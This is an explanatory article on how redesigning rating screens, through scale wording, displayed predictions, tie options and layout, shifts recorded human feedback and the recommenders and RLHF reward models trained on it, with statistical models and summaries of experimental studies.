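# How changes to rating interfaces shift human feedback data and the models trained on it

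## What a recorded rating is and how it becomes training data

Developers of chatbots, film recommenders and music services train their systems partly on human feedback that people enter on a screen, such as star ratings, thumbs up or down, and choices between two answers. Training uses only these entries, so redesigning the screen can change the training data and the resulting system even when people's opinions of the material stay the same.

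Take one person and one chatbot answer, on how to descale a kettle. She finds the answer correct, clear and useful, though nothing out of the ordinary. Below it is a row of five stars with a description for each step: four stars mean "correct, clear, and useful", five mean "correct, clear, and notably helpful". She clicks four. Some weeks later the company rewrites the descriptions, and five stars now mean "fully answered my question". She meets the same answer again, thinks of it exactly what she thought before, and clicks five. (The rater and the second set of descriptions are fictional. The first set is an example scale from Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with such data.)

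### Latent judgement and recorded label

The rater's *latent judgement* is her opinion of the answer, which nobody observes. The *recorded label* is the four or five in the company's database. The label depends on her judgement and on the interface she used to enter the rating.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change people's recorded choices without changing the values behind them. They taught people a small driving game on a grid, including the exact points each move earns, and then asked them to choose between two short routes. Because the researchers had set the points, they knew what participants were supposed to value, which is unknown in ordinary data collection. In one experiment, the groups differed only in the question on the screen: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate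 outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The choices moved slightly towards what each question emphasised, though with nine people per group, only the "immediate outcomes" wording had a statistically significant effect.

Raters may not always have a judgement to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They also cite a classic result in which people choose A over B directly but then rate B higher on a scale, which is hard to explain if each item has a single hidden score. They still think a label works tolerably as a measurement when raters agree on what they are evaluating, hold stable views, and have an interface that captures those views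 without systematic distortion. Many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet those conditions. It is therefore safer to assume a latent judgement when raters are asked which of two summaries has the date wrong than when they are asked which of two answers is politically neutral.

### The parts of an interface

An *interface version* is one fixed combination of everything that can affect how a person's judgement becomes a label:

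- the question, such as "Which response is better?"
- the response options: how many steps, what words go with them, whether there is a button for a tie
- the layout: one answer at a time or two side by side, and in what order
- the displayed information, meaning whatever is on the screen besides the item itself
- the instructions that raters read beforehand
- the effort needed to answer, from a single click to a written justification

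A change to any one of these makes a new version, even if the designers regard it as cosmetic.

The robotics study *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used a simple interface. Five volunteers watched pairs of animations and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better performance. They could press the space bar to record a tie, but the instructions told them to avoid ties. The interface showed the robot's total reward above each animation as a reference for close calls, though in some comparisons most volunteers preferred the performance with the lower total. Even so, data collected without the totals, or with ties freely allowed, would come from a different version of the interface.

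Layout can vary within a single project. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a study of implicit feedback from chatbot users, some tasks showed one text box, with a five-point quality scale and a question comparing the current answer with the previous one. Other tasks showed two boxes side by side and asked which answer was better. The order in which raters make their judgments may also matter. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a screen with the user's query, the candidate answers, a machine-written analysis of what the user wanted, and retrieved reference notes. Annotators score each answer separately on points such as factual grounding and safety before comparing the answers. A rater who has just checked both answers for factual grounding probably still has it in mind when comparing them.

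There is some evidence that the information shown to annotators affects how useful their labels are for training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trains models to score chatbot answers, compared three set-ups with the same annotators. When they saw only the conversation and two answers, the new labels raised the scoring model's average result by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the type of task, the qualities wanted and the guidelines raised it by 1.1 points, and adding search engines and other language models as well raised it by 3.2. The annotators labelled a different (though similar) set of pairs each time, so the experiment does not show how many individual labels would have flipped. It also does not isolate the effect of how judgements are recorded, because an annotator with a search engine may find out that an answer is false and change her judgement as well as her label.

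### Formats of feedback and the people who give it

A star rating assigns a number to one item, and a thumbs up or down assigns it one of two values. In a pairwise choice, the person sees two items, usually two answers to the same prompt, and picks one. A graded preference also records how strongly the person prefers one item to the other. A common five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used eight points and no tie.

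Developers usually discard the grades before training, so any of the four points on A's side becomes "A chosen". A rater who only slightly prefers A may well press "tie" on the five-point scale. The eight-point scale has no tie option, so she has to take a side, and the database then holds a win for A. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, that the number of steps and the option of a tie both change the data.

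Developers can also convert ratings into pairs, for instance by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Rewording the star descriptions then affects the pairs too. If the new wording raises an answer's rating from four to five, and the other answer already had a five, the two are tied and no longer form a training pair.

Much of this data comes from paid annotators, who follow detailed written instructions and often use a screen built for the task. In Anthropic's early interface, they talked with the model, chose between two possible replies, and could add notes or an overall rating. The rest comes from people using a product. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side; Arena, a public site that compares models by visitors' votes, includes a tie button; and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the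 user selects. Product users rarely read instructions and choose when to answer, so even the same buttons can effectively be a different interface for them.

### From labels to a trained model

A recommender's training data is a table with one row per rating: who rated, which item, how many stars, and usually when. A common design, matrix factorisation, predicts the rating of user $u$ for item $i$ as

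$$\hat y_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_u$ is how generous the user is, $b_i$ is how well people rate the item in general, and the product $p_u \cdot q_i$ is the match between the user's tastes and the item's qualities. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the squared gaps between predicted and recorded stars, summed over the table, are as small as possible (with a penalty on extreme values). The recommender then predicts ratings for items the user has not seen and puts the highest at the top of the page.

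Language models learn from ratings less directly, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and use them to fit a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they generate answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human rates the answers in that last step, so any effect of the interface on the reward model's scores carries over into the training signal.

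The usual link between choices and scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952. It gives every item a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a growing gap pushes it towards one. Only the gap matters: adding ten to every score changes nothing. To fit the scores, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison with chosen answer $c$ and rejected answer $r$ is

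$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. If the recorded label is "A", the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$, and training widens the gap a little. If the label is "B", the loss is $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$, and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. Over many raters, these changes cancel out when 69 per cent of the labels are for A. Training therefore moves the gap towards the value where the predicted chance matches the recorded share of choices, whatever produced that share.

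If the interface allows ties, developers can drop them or count a tie as half a vote for each answer. With half votes, the loss on a tied pair is smallest when the two answers have equal scores.

### Stationarity, and what pooling breaks

A process is *stationary* when the probabilities that govern it stay the same over time. For feedback the relevant probabilities are those of each possible label for a given item. Write $x$ for the item, $z$ for the latent judgement, $v$ for the interface version and $y$ for the recorded label. Then

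$$P(y \mid x, v) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid z, v).$$

The factor $P(z \mid x)$ describes what people think of the item. The factor $P(y \mid z, v)$ describes how a judgement turns into a label, and a common model uses thresholds that a judgement must pass to earn each further star. *Preference drift* is a change over time in $P(z \mid x)$, and a *measurement change* is a change in $P(y \mid z, v)$. Either one makes the data non-stationary. The formula is a simplification, because a search tool or a reference note can change what the rater thinks, and $v$ then belongs in both factors.

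Both training procedures add up a loss over all the rows as if a single distribution $P(y \mid x)$ had produced them. That assumption fails when someone pools labels from two interface versions and keeps no column for the version. The fit then approximates a mixture,

$$\sum_v w_v(x)\,P(y \mid x, v),$$

in which $w_v(x)$ is the share of item $x$'s labels that happened to come from version $v$. Go back to the kettle answer and suppose that every rater behaves like the one above, with fours under the old descriptions and fives under the new. If the labels are half old and half new, least squares pulls the prediction towards 4.5, which is right for neither version. Unequal shares do more harm. An answer with 80 per cent of its ratings from the old version averages 4.2, and an equally good answer with 80 per cent from the new version averages 4.8. The recommender ranks the newer one higher, and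 the whole gap comes from the date of the redesign.

Pairwise data is less prone to this fault. A change that raises the rater's view of both answers equally cancels out, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between their scores. But a change can also favour one answer. Suppose a new layout displays reference notes, and the share of raters who pick A rises from 69 to 80 per cent. The score gap that fits the old labels is 0.8, and the gap that fits the new ones is about 1.39. An equal mix of old and new labels gives a gap of about 1.07.

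*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors weights their preferences by an implicit rule that nobody chose. By analogy, pooling labels from different interface versions weights each version by the number of labels collected under it, which mostly reflects release dates and budgets.

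Preference datasets probably often mix interface versions. Lambert describes a typical contract as weekly batches over about six weeks, with the early weeks used for calibration while the buyer narrows down goals and methods. If the buyer revises the instructions during that time, the purchased data comes from more than one interface version.

It is hard to tell from public evidence how much this matters for language models. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert calls the design of these interfaces "more of an art than a science" because the effect of subtle changes on how people interact with a model is not well studied. For example, he says users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. He also lists how to measure an interface's effect on the data among the field's open questions. Outsiders can do little to answer it because, by his account,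 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Survey researchers have started to make the same complaint. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) treats RLHF as a form of survey research and finds that current practice falls short of that field's standards, including on whether the questions measure what they are supposed to measure. The best-documented interface changes, including the one behind a sudden jump in Netflix's film ratings in 2004, come from older rating systems rather than RLHF.

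## How the interface changes the answer people give

Statisticians often describe ratings with a *threshold model*, which separates the different things an interface can change. It treats a rater's latent judgement as a number $u$ on a continuous line:

$$u = \theta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\theta$ is the item's typical value to raters, and $\varepsilon$ is noise: differences between people, mood, carelessness. The rating scale divides the line at points called *cutpoints*, written $\tau$. The system records category $k$ when

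$$\tau_{k-1} < u \le \tau_k,$$

and the lowest and highest categories are open-ended. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of raters who record category $k$ is

$$P(y=k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-\theta}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-\theta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

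In the kettle example, the new star descriptions made five stars easier to earn, which in this model means a lower top cutpoint. Suppose that judgements of an answer follow a standard normal distribution ($\theta = 0$, $\sigma = 1$) and that the top cutpoint drops from 1.0 to 0.8. The share of top ratings rises by a third, from 15.9 to 21.2 per cent. No judgement has changed, but the 5.3 per cent of raters whose judgements lie between 0.8 and 1.0 now give five stars instead of four.

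### What an interface can move

An interface can also change the noise in the ratings. Raters who compare two long answers on a small phone screen will probably miss more details, and their judgements will scatter more widely around $\theta$.

The interface can change which qualities enter $\theta$. If an answer is accurate but curt, raters will weigh those qualities differently when asked about helpfulness than when asked about correctness. This is harder to classify than a shift in cutpoints, because a rater's views of the answer's accuracy and tone may stay the same while she combines them differently.

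Finally, the interface can change who answers. If a rating requires a written comment, people with mild opinions may not bother. Suppose that only raters with judgements below −0.5 or above 0.5 respond. With the top cutpoint still at 1.0, top ratings make up 25.7 per cent of the data, even though each respondent gives the same label as before.

The table applies some of these changes to a three-step scale with cutpoints at −1 and 1. The last row shows a real change of opinion for comparison. All the figures are calculated from the model, not measured.

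| Change | Bottom | Middle | Top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.9% | 68.3% | 15.9% |
| Top cutpoint falls to 0.8 | 15.9% | 62.9% | 21.2% |
| Noise rises by a quarter | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Every judgement rises by 0.2 | 11.5% | 67.3% | 21.2% |

The share of top ratings is the same in the last three rows, so it is not enough to identify what changed. The shares of the other categories help in some cases, but if both cutpoints fall by 0.2, every share matches the last row. No amount of data on this one item could then distinguish a more lenient scale from a better opinion.

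Pairwise choices fit the same model. A rater picks answer A over answer B when $\theta_A - \theta_B$ plus some noise is above zero. If the noise has a logistic distribution, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A tie button adds two cutpoints, one on each side of zero, and the rater presses it when the difference she perceives falls between them. If A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, 69 per cent of raters pick A when they have to choose. With tie cutpoints at −0.5 and 0.5, 57 per cent pick A, 21 per cent pick B and 21 per cent press the tie button. If the developer then drops the ties, A's share of the remaining votes rises to 73 per cent, because raters who saw little difference are no longer counted.

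### The words on the scale

The clearest experimental evidence on wording comes from an online labour market. Ratings on such platforms are often too inflated to help clients tell good workers from mediocre ones. To test whether different answer options could help, Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, added a question to the form clients use to review freelancers and ran a randomised trial that varied its phrasing and answer options. The top rating made up 80.6 per cent of answers on a numeric scale, but at most 35.8 per cent on any scale that described each step in words.

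Clients were assigned to a version at random, so differences in the freelancers or in the clients' standards cannot easily explain a gap of that size. In the threshold model, with standard normal judgements, the top cutpoint is −0.86 if 80.6 per cent of ratings fall in the top category and 0.36 if 35.8 per cent do. The wording would therefore have moved the cutpoint by about 1.2 standard deviations, six times the shift in the example above. This calculation attributes the whole effect to the cutpoints, but some of it may have arisen because the new wording also changed what clients thought about when they answered.

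If ratings are independent, two randomly chosen freelancers both get the top rating 65 per cent of the time on the numeric scale, and at most 13 per cent of the time on the verbal ones. When both get the top numeric rating, a system that learns from those labels cannot distinguish them, even if their clients had very different opinions of them. However, clients answered the experimental question in addition to the usual form, so the trial does not directly show whether the verbal scales would stay informative for years as a platform's main rating, with freelancers' incomes depending on the top option.

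Other changes of scale seem to affect people's answers much less. Cosley and colleagues found in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) that people rated fairly consistently across different scales. People may be able to translate an opinion they already hold into whatever steps are available, as long as the steps keep their usual meaning. Garg and Johari's verbal scales, by contrast, changed the meaning of the top step.

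### Predictions and other information on the screen

Many recommender systems show a predicted rating next to the buttons for entering the user's own. Cosley and colleagues found that users tended to rate towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate. At least some users also noticed that something was wrong when a system manipulated its predictions.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, measured how much a displayed prediction shifts people's ratings under seven display designs. Participants in their laboratory experiment first rated a set of jokes, and a recommender used those ratings to predict how they would rate others. They then read more jokes, saw a prediction for each, and entered a rating. The researchers had raised some of the predictions by one star, lowered others by one star, and left the rest alone. They measured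 the effect by subtracting the recommender's original prediction from the participant's rating. On jokes with no displayed prediction, the recommender's predictions were off by only 0.005 stars on average, so the original predictions were a reasonable baseline.

Every design biased ratings toward the prediction shown. When the prediction was a precise number, ratings were 0.80 stars higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one. The gap was 0.77 for a vaguer number, 0.67 for stars alone, 0.60 for stars with a number, 0.49 for a precise graphical bar, 0.48 for a vague bar, and 0.45 for a binary recommendation. When Adomavicius and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics, the precise number had a significantly larger effect than the binary recommendation and the vague bar, but its effect did not differ significantly from those of the other four displays. As a group,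 numbers had a larger effect than bars, and precision made no detectable difference.

The raised and lowered predictions were two stars apart, so with a precise number the ratings followed them about 40 per cent of the way. One can write this into the threshold model as

$$u = \theta + \lambda(d - \theta) + \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the displayed prediction and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull, here about 0.4. An accurate prediction has $d = \theta$ and changes nothing on average, which matches the near-zero shift that the researchers saw with unaltered predictions. The trouble comes when the recommender is wrong. If it overrates a joke by one star, the user's new rating is too high by roughly 0.4 stars, and a recommender that retrains on that rating corrects only part of its own mistake. Adomavicius and colleagues warn of this kind of contamination. The figure of 0.4 is an average,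 and the experiment did not follow a recommender through repeated retraining.

A prediction could change what people think of a joke, or only the rating they enter. A second experiment bears on this. It varied the format of the prediction and the format of the response separately, so that some participants saw a number and answered on a graphical bar, or the reverse. The gap between raised and lowered predictions was 0.79 stars when both were numbers and 0.70 when both were graphical. In the mixed conditions it fell to 0.55 and 0.49. If predictions worked only by making the jokes seem funnier, the response format should not have mattered. Part of the pull therefore probably arises when people turn a judgement into a rating, perhaps because a displayed 4.2 is easy to copy into a box that asks for a number. The rest remains even when the formats differ, and could be a real change in opinion.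 (In this second experiment, unlike the first, numerical displays did not have a reliably larger effect than graphical ones.)

An interface can show annotators supporting material instead of a verdict on the item. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* comparison, the gain from new labels rose from 0.4 to 1.1 to 3.2 points as annotators had more of this material. In the threshold model, that would mean less noise, or a $\theta$ that depends more on whether the answer is true. But the gains measure the reward model's quality, not a shift in labels over time, so we can't use them to estimate how much a company's labels would change on the day it added a search box.

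### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study of how rating format affects feedback on language models, found that raters often ordered answers differently when they scored them separately than when they compared them directly. If each answer had a single $\theta$, the two orders would match, apart from noise and ties. The study collected scores from one to seven for individual answers, worked out which answer in each pair had the higher score, and compared the result with direct choices. The two disagreed about 60 per cent of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Humans tended to give higher scores to denser answers, but put more weight on accuracy when they compared two answers side by side.

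Ratings and direct comparisons would sometimes disagree even if every rater had one stable opinion, because two answers that both earn a six are tied on the scale, while a direct comparison may still reveal a small difference between them. The finding about density and accuracy is harder to explain that way, because it implies that the format changed which qualities people weighed. It fits the reversals between choosing and rating that Ghafouri and colleagues cite from behavioural research. The 60 per cent figure is for chatbot answers from 2023 and may not apply to current models, whose answers are longer and whose errors are often harder to spot.

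### Steering choices in a driving game

The studies above cannot check a label against what the rater valued. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closer, because participants in their driving game knew the exact points at stake. They asked whether an interface could make people's choices fit the *preference model* that a training algorithm assumes, which is the rule linking a person's values to her choices.

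They worked mainly with two models of how people choose between routes. Under *partial return*, people favour the route that collects more points along the way. Under *regret*, they favour the route that loses fewer points relative to the best possible driving. The models differ only in the quantity they compare. In both, the chance of choosing a route is a logistic function of the difference in that quantity between the two routes, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

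Partial return and regret can rank the same two routes differently, as an invented example shows. Each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. Route A takes three moves, picks up a coin and ends six moves from the goal. Route B takes three moves, picks up no coins and ends two moves from the goal. A has scored −2 points and B −3, so A is better by partial return. If there are no more coins on the way, the best possible final score is 42 after A and 45 after B, so B is better by regret.

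The researchers tried to push choices towards one model or the other in three ways:

- They displayed each route's partial return or its regret next to it, without telling participants to use the figure.
- They trained participants to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it, with practice rounds and feedback.
- They changed only the question above the two routes.

They also repeated the training experiment with a new game for the actual choices, and repeated the question experiment in a version of the game that involved chance. The table shows how often people chose the route the target model favours, with and without each intervention.

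| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention/control) | Control | Intervention | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
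| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Question only | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Question only | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Question only, with chance | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
| Question only, with chance | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

Displaying the figures had a large effect, but developers could rarely use this method, because anyone who can calculate the true score of every route does not need human feedback. The result is more useful for showing that a number on the screen can change a quarter of the choices, even when the instructions do not mention that number.

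Training worked about as well and is practical. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from one to seven. The regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group 4.2. Many people in the partial-return group were therefore choosing by a rule they did not fully accept, and their labels reflected the training as well as their own view of the better route. In the new game, regret training had no effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and participants in that group found it harder to concentrate. People also chose largely by regret without any training, so training had less room to change their choices.

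Changing the question had the weakest effect. Asking which path had better immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about ten points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly change agreement with regret. The share of matching choices fell slightly, although the paper's summary table marks it as a small rise.

In the version with chance, a car that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random. A good decision can then end badly, so the researchers needed a third preference model, *change in expected return*, which adds the points a route earned to the change in the car's prospects from start to end. (Without chance, it ranks routes in the same order as regret.) To encourage people to choose according to this model, they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither this question nor the one about decision-making significantly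 changed how well people's choices agreed with the model it was meant to encourage. But the "start with" question did make the choices significantly more likely under the regret model. Rewording a question can therefore change the data in a way the designer didn't intend.

These experiments have the advantage of random assignment, and in the question experiment every group judged the same set of at most 450 route pairs. But the groups were small. The significance tests in the question experiment compare hundreds of individual choices from only nine people per group. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers also excluded 33 of that experiment's 60 participants, mostly for failing a comprehension and attention screen. Less careful raters might respond to the wording differently.

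Applying these results from a driving game to chatbots relies on analogy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language-model feedback concerns a single answer, where the differences between their preference models largely disappear. A question about "immediate outcomes" also has no obvious counterpart when someone compares two recipes. It seems likely that people rating chatbots would also choose differently when the screen changes, even if their knowledge of what is valuable stayed the same, but the effect would probably not be the same size.

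### Relabelling and reordering

Some interface changes only relabel the scale, while others change which item comes out ahead. If every rater's cutpoints move in the same way and nothing else changes, the order of the items is usually safe. Suppose that answer A has a higher $\theta$ than answer B and that judgements of both are equally noisy. Then wherever the cutpoints lie, A has a better chance than B of reaching any given star, and so a higher average rating. A stricter scale lowers both averages, and a lenient one may push both so close to the top that a small sample cannot separate them, but neither puts B ahead. (This holds within one interface version. Pooling versions can still reverse the order, as in the kettle example.)

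Changing how much weight raters give to different qualities can reverse which answer they prefer, even if their opinion of each quality stays the same. Suppose that answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for thoroughness, and B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the question leads raters to give accuracy 70 per cent of the weight and thoroughness the rest, A wins by 0.75 to 0.66. If accuracy gets only 40 per cent, B wins by 0.72 to 0.60.

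Displayed predictions can also reorder items, because each item has its own prediction. If a recommender overrates one of two equally funny jokes by a star and underrates the other by a star, the pull that Adomavicius and colleagues measured for precise numbers would leave their ratings 0.8 stars apart. The driving-game choices are also a change in order, since choosing a different route means ranking the two routes differently. Garg and Johari's result looks mostly like relabelling, though some freelancers may also have changed places, which a shift in the share of top ratings wouldn't show.

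Whether a change is a pure relabelling or a reordering affects how old data can be used. After a pure relabelling, one rule for the whole scale, such as "an old four counts as a new five", can be roughly right for every item, but no such rule exists after a reordering, because two items with the same old label may need different new ones.

Even a change of cutpoints can reverse the order of two items when raters disagree more about one than the other. For example, a safe answer might have $\theta = 0.5$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a divisive answer $\theta = 0.3$ and a standard deviation of 1.5. If a thumbs-up requires a judgement above zero, 84 per cent of raters give one to the safe answer and 58 per cent to the divisive answer. If a redesign raises the cutpoint to 1.0, for instance by replacing "good" with "excellent", and the raters' judgements stay the same, those shares fall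 to 16 per cent for the safe answer and 32 per cent for the divisive one.

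## Telling an interface change from a change in preferences, raters or material

When average ratings rise in the week of a redesign, the new interface may be the cause, but raters may also have come to like the material more, different people may have started rating, or the material may have improved. A company needs to know why ratings rose before it corrects its old labels. If a chatbot's answers got better, the old ratings were right for the old answers, and raising them would hide the improvement.

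### Four causes of a shift

Write $a$ for a rater, and keep $x$ for the item, $z$ for the latent judgement and $y$ for the recorded label. The average label in period $t$ is then

$$\bar y_t = \sum_x P_t(x)\sum_a P_t(a\mid x)\sum_z P_t(z\mid x,a)\sum_y y\,P_t(y\mid z,a).$$

The four probabilities describe, from left to right, which items people rate, who rates them, what the raters think of the items, and which label they enter given that opinion. The average can shift only if at least one of the four changes. For each cause, the table gives an invented example of how it alone could raise a chatbot's share of thumbs-up ratings from 60 to 66 per cent.

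| Cause | What changes | How 60 per cent becomes 66 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed material | $P_t(x)$ | Answers to easy questions get a thumbs-up 80% of the time and answers to hard ones 40%. Easy questions go from 50% to 65% of the total. |
| Changed rater population | $P_t(a\mid x)$ | Newcomers give a thumbs-up 70% of the time and experienced users 50%. Newcomers go from 50% to 80% of raters. |
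| Preference drift | $P_t(z\mid x,a)$ | Every judgement rises by 0.16 standard deviations. |
| Measurement change | $P_t(y\mid z,a)$ | The cutpoint for a thumbs-up falls by 0.16 standard deviations. |

Average ratings from two periods aren't enough to tell whether the interface, the preferences, the raters or the material changed. The average can even stay flat when a new scale makes ratings stricter, if more generous raters join at the same time. Some training methods assume that any change over time is preference drift, so they would treat the effect of new star descriptions as a change in taste.

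A single redesign can change feedback data through several mechanisms. A simpler rating button, for example, might lower the threshold for a thumbs-up and also bring in people who had never bothered to rate before.

### What has to stay the same

Comparing the same items before and after the interface change rules out changes in the material, which can reverse an apparent trend, as Spinelli and Crovella (2018) found in *Unravelling the Dynamics of Online Ratings*. They ordered each film's ratings from first to 200th and averaged across films at each position, using data from Amazon, Rotten Tomatoes and Twitter. On all three, the average seemed to rise as ratings accumulated. But films with few ratings dropped out along the way, and well-liked films tend to attract more ratings. When they kept only films with at least 200 ratings, the average still rose on Rotten Tomatoes, but it fell on Twitter,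 and on Amazon it fell and then recovered.

They then fitted a model that separates each user's usual generosity from changes in that generosity, and each film's usual rating from changes in its rating. Changes in who was rating accounted for about half of the movement on Amazon, and for about half among the films with the strongest trends on the other two platforms. Individual users' averages hardly moved. On Rotten Tomatoes, professional critics wrote most of the early reviews and gave lower ratings than the general public, who arrived later, so the average could rise without any reviewer becoming more generous.

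This model would be poorly suited to detecting a redesign because it measures time from each film's first rating. A new screen would arrive when films were at different ages, so its effect would be spread across the curve.

Using the same raters again rules out a change in the population, but other things can still change. PRISM is a dataset of chatbot ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave in 2023. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought 530 of them back two years later to test personalised models. In the first round, participants scored up to four opening answers and continued talking only to the model they had scored highest. In the second, they picked a favourite opening answer, talked to four models in parallel panels, and then scored each whole conversation. The models were also new, and the participants had lived through two years of rapid AI adoption. A difference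 in someone's scores between the rounds could therefore come from their preferences, the models or the interface.

If the raters and items stay the same, the remaining explanations for a shift in ratings are a drift in preferences and the new interface. To separate the two, some comparable raters need to keep using the old interface. If thumbs-up ratings rise from 60 to 66 per cent on the new screen and from 60 to 62 per cent on the old one over the same weeks, drift explains about two points and the new screen about four. Asking people to judge the same item twice on an unchanged screen also shows how much their labels vary without an interface change.

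An outside criterion is a measure of the item taken independently of the rating interface, such as the points in the driving game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, or a fact-checker's count of errors in an answer. If accuracy ratings rise while the error count stays the same, the rise is unlikely to come from better answers. Such a criterion is easy to find for wrong dates but hard for tone.

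### Measurement invariance

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a name for the condition that makes labels comparable. *Measurement invariance* holds when people with the same latent judgement have the same chance of giving each label, whichever group they belong to. Applied to two interface versions, the condition is

$$P(y \mid z, v=\text{old}) = P(y \mid z, v=\text{new})$$

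for every judgement and every label. A measurement change is a failure of this equation.

Partial failures are common, and some do less damage than others. Suppose the average label on version $v$ is a linear function of the judgement $z$, $\nu_v + \lambda_v z$. If the old screen has $\nu = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer with $z=1$ averages 3.5 stars and one with $z=2$ averages 4.0. If the new screen has $\nu = 3.4$ and the same $\lambda$, they average 3.9 and 4.4. The gap between the answers is half a star on both screens, so gaps are comparable even though averages are not. Psychometricians call equal $\lambda$ *metric* invariance, and equal $\lambda$ and $\nu$ *scalar* invariance. If $\lambda$ differs between the screens, the gaps are not comparable either.

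Ghafouri and colleagues apply the idea to the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the difference. The usual check is a test for *differential item functioning*, which matches people from two groups on their overall level and looks for items that still get different labels. The test needs some items that work the same way in both groups. If a redesign adds 0.4 stars to every item, the matching treats the shift as a difference in overall level, and the test does not detect it.

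### Raters who disagree with themselves

All of this assumes that there is a judgement to measure. To find the cases where there may be none, Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion and responds because the task requires it.
- A *constructed preference* is an opinion that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so another occasion can produce another opinion.
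- A *measurement artifact* comes from the process itself, for instance when a rater misunderstands the scale or does not read the answer.
- A *genuine preference* is a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled.

One proposal uses four tests of consistency: ask the same question later, reword it, swap the order of the options, and compare answers to different questions about the same value. Low consistency over time suggests a non-attitude, sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference, and order effects suggest that the rater is taking shortcuts. None of the tests detects a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative".

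They tried the first test on PRISM. In about 20 per cent of 683 pairs of near-identical items, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In a wider pool of pairs in the appendix, the figure is 55 per cent at the same similarity threshold. They then examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same answer from the same model, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as an unsettled genuine preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be read as either balanced or evasive.

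The finding that 57 per cent had no opinion applies only to the 44 cases, which the researchers picked for their inconsistency, and not to PRISM's raters in general. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about the exchange. And PRISM showed several answers at once, so a rater might give a greeting 100 next to a broken reply and 10 next to a warmer one. That rater would have an opinion about how the greeting compared with the other answers.

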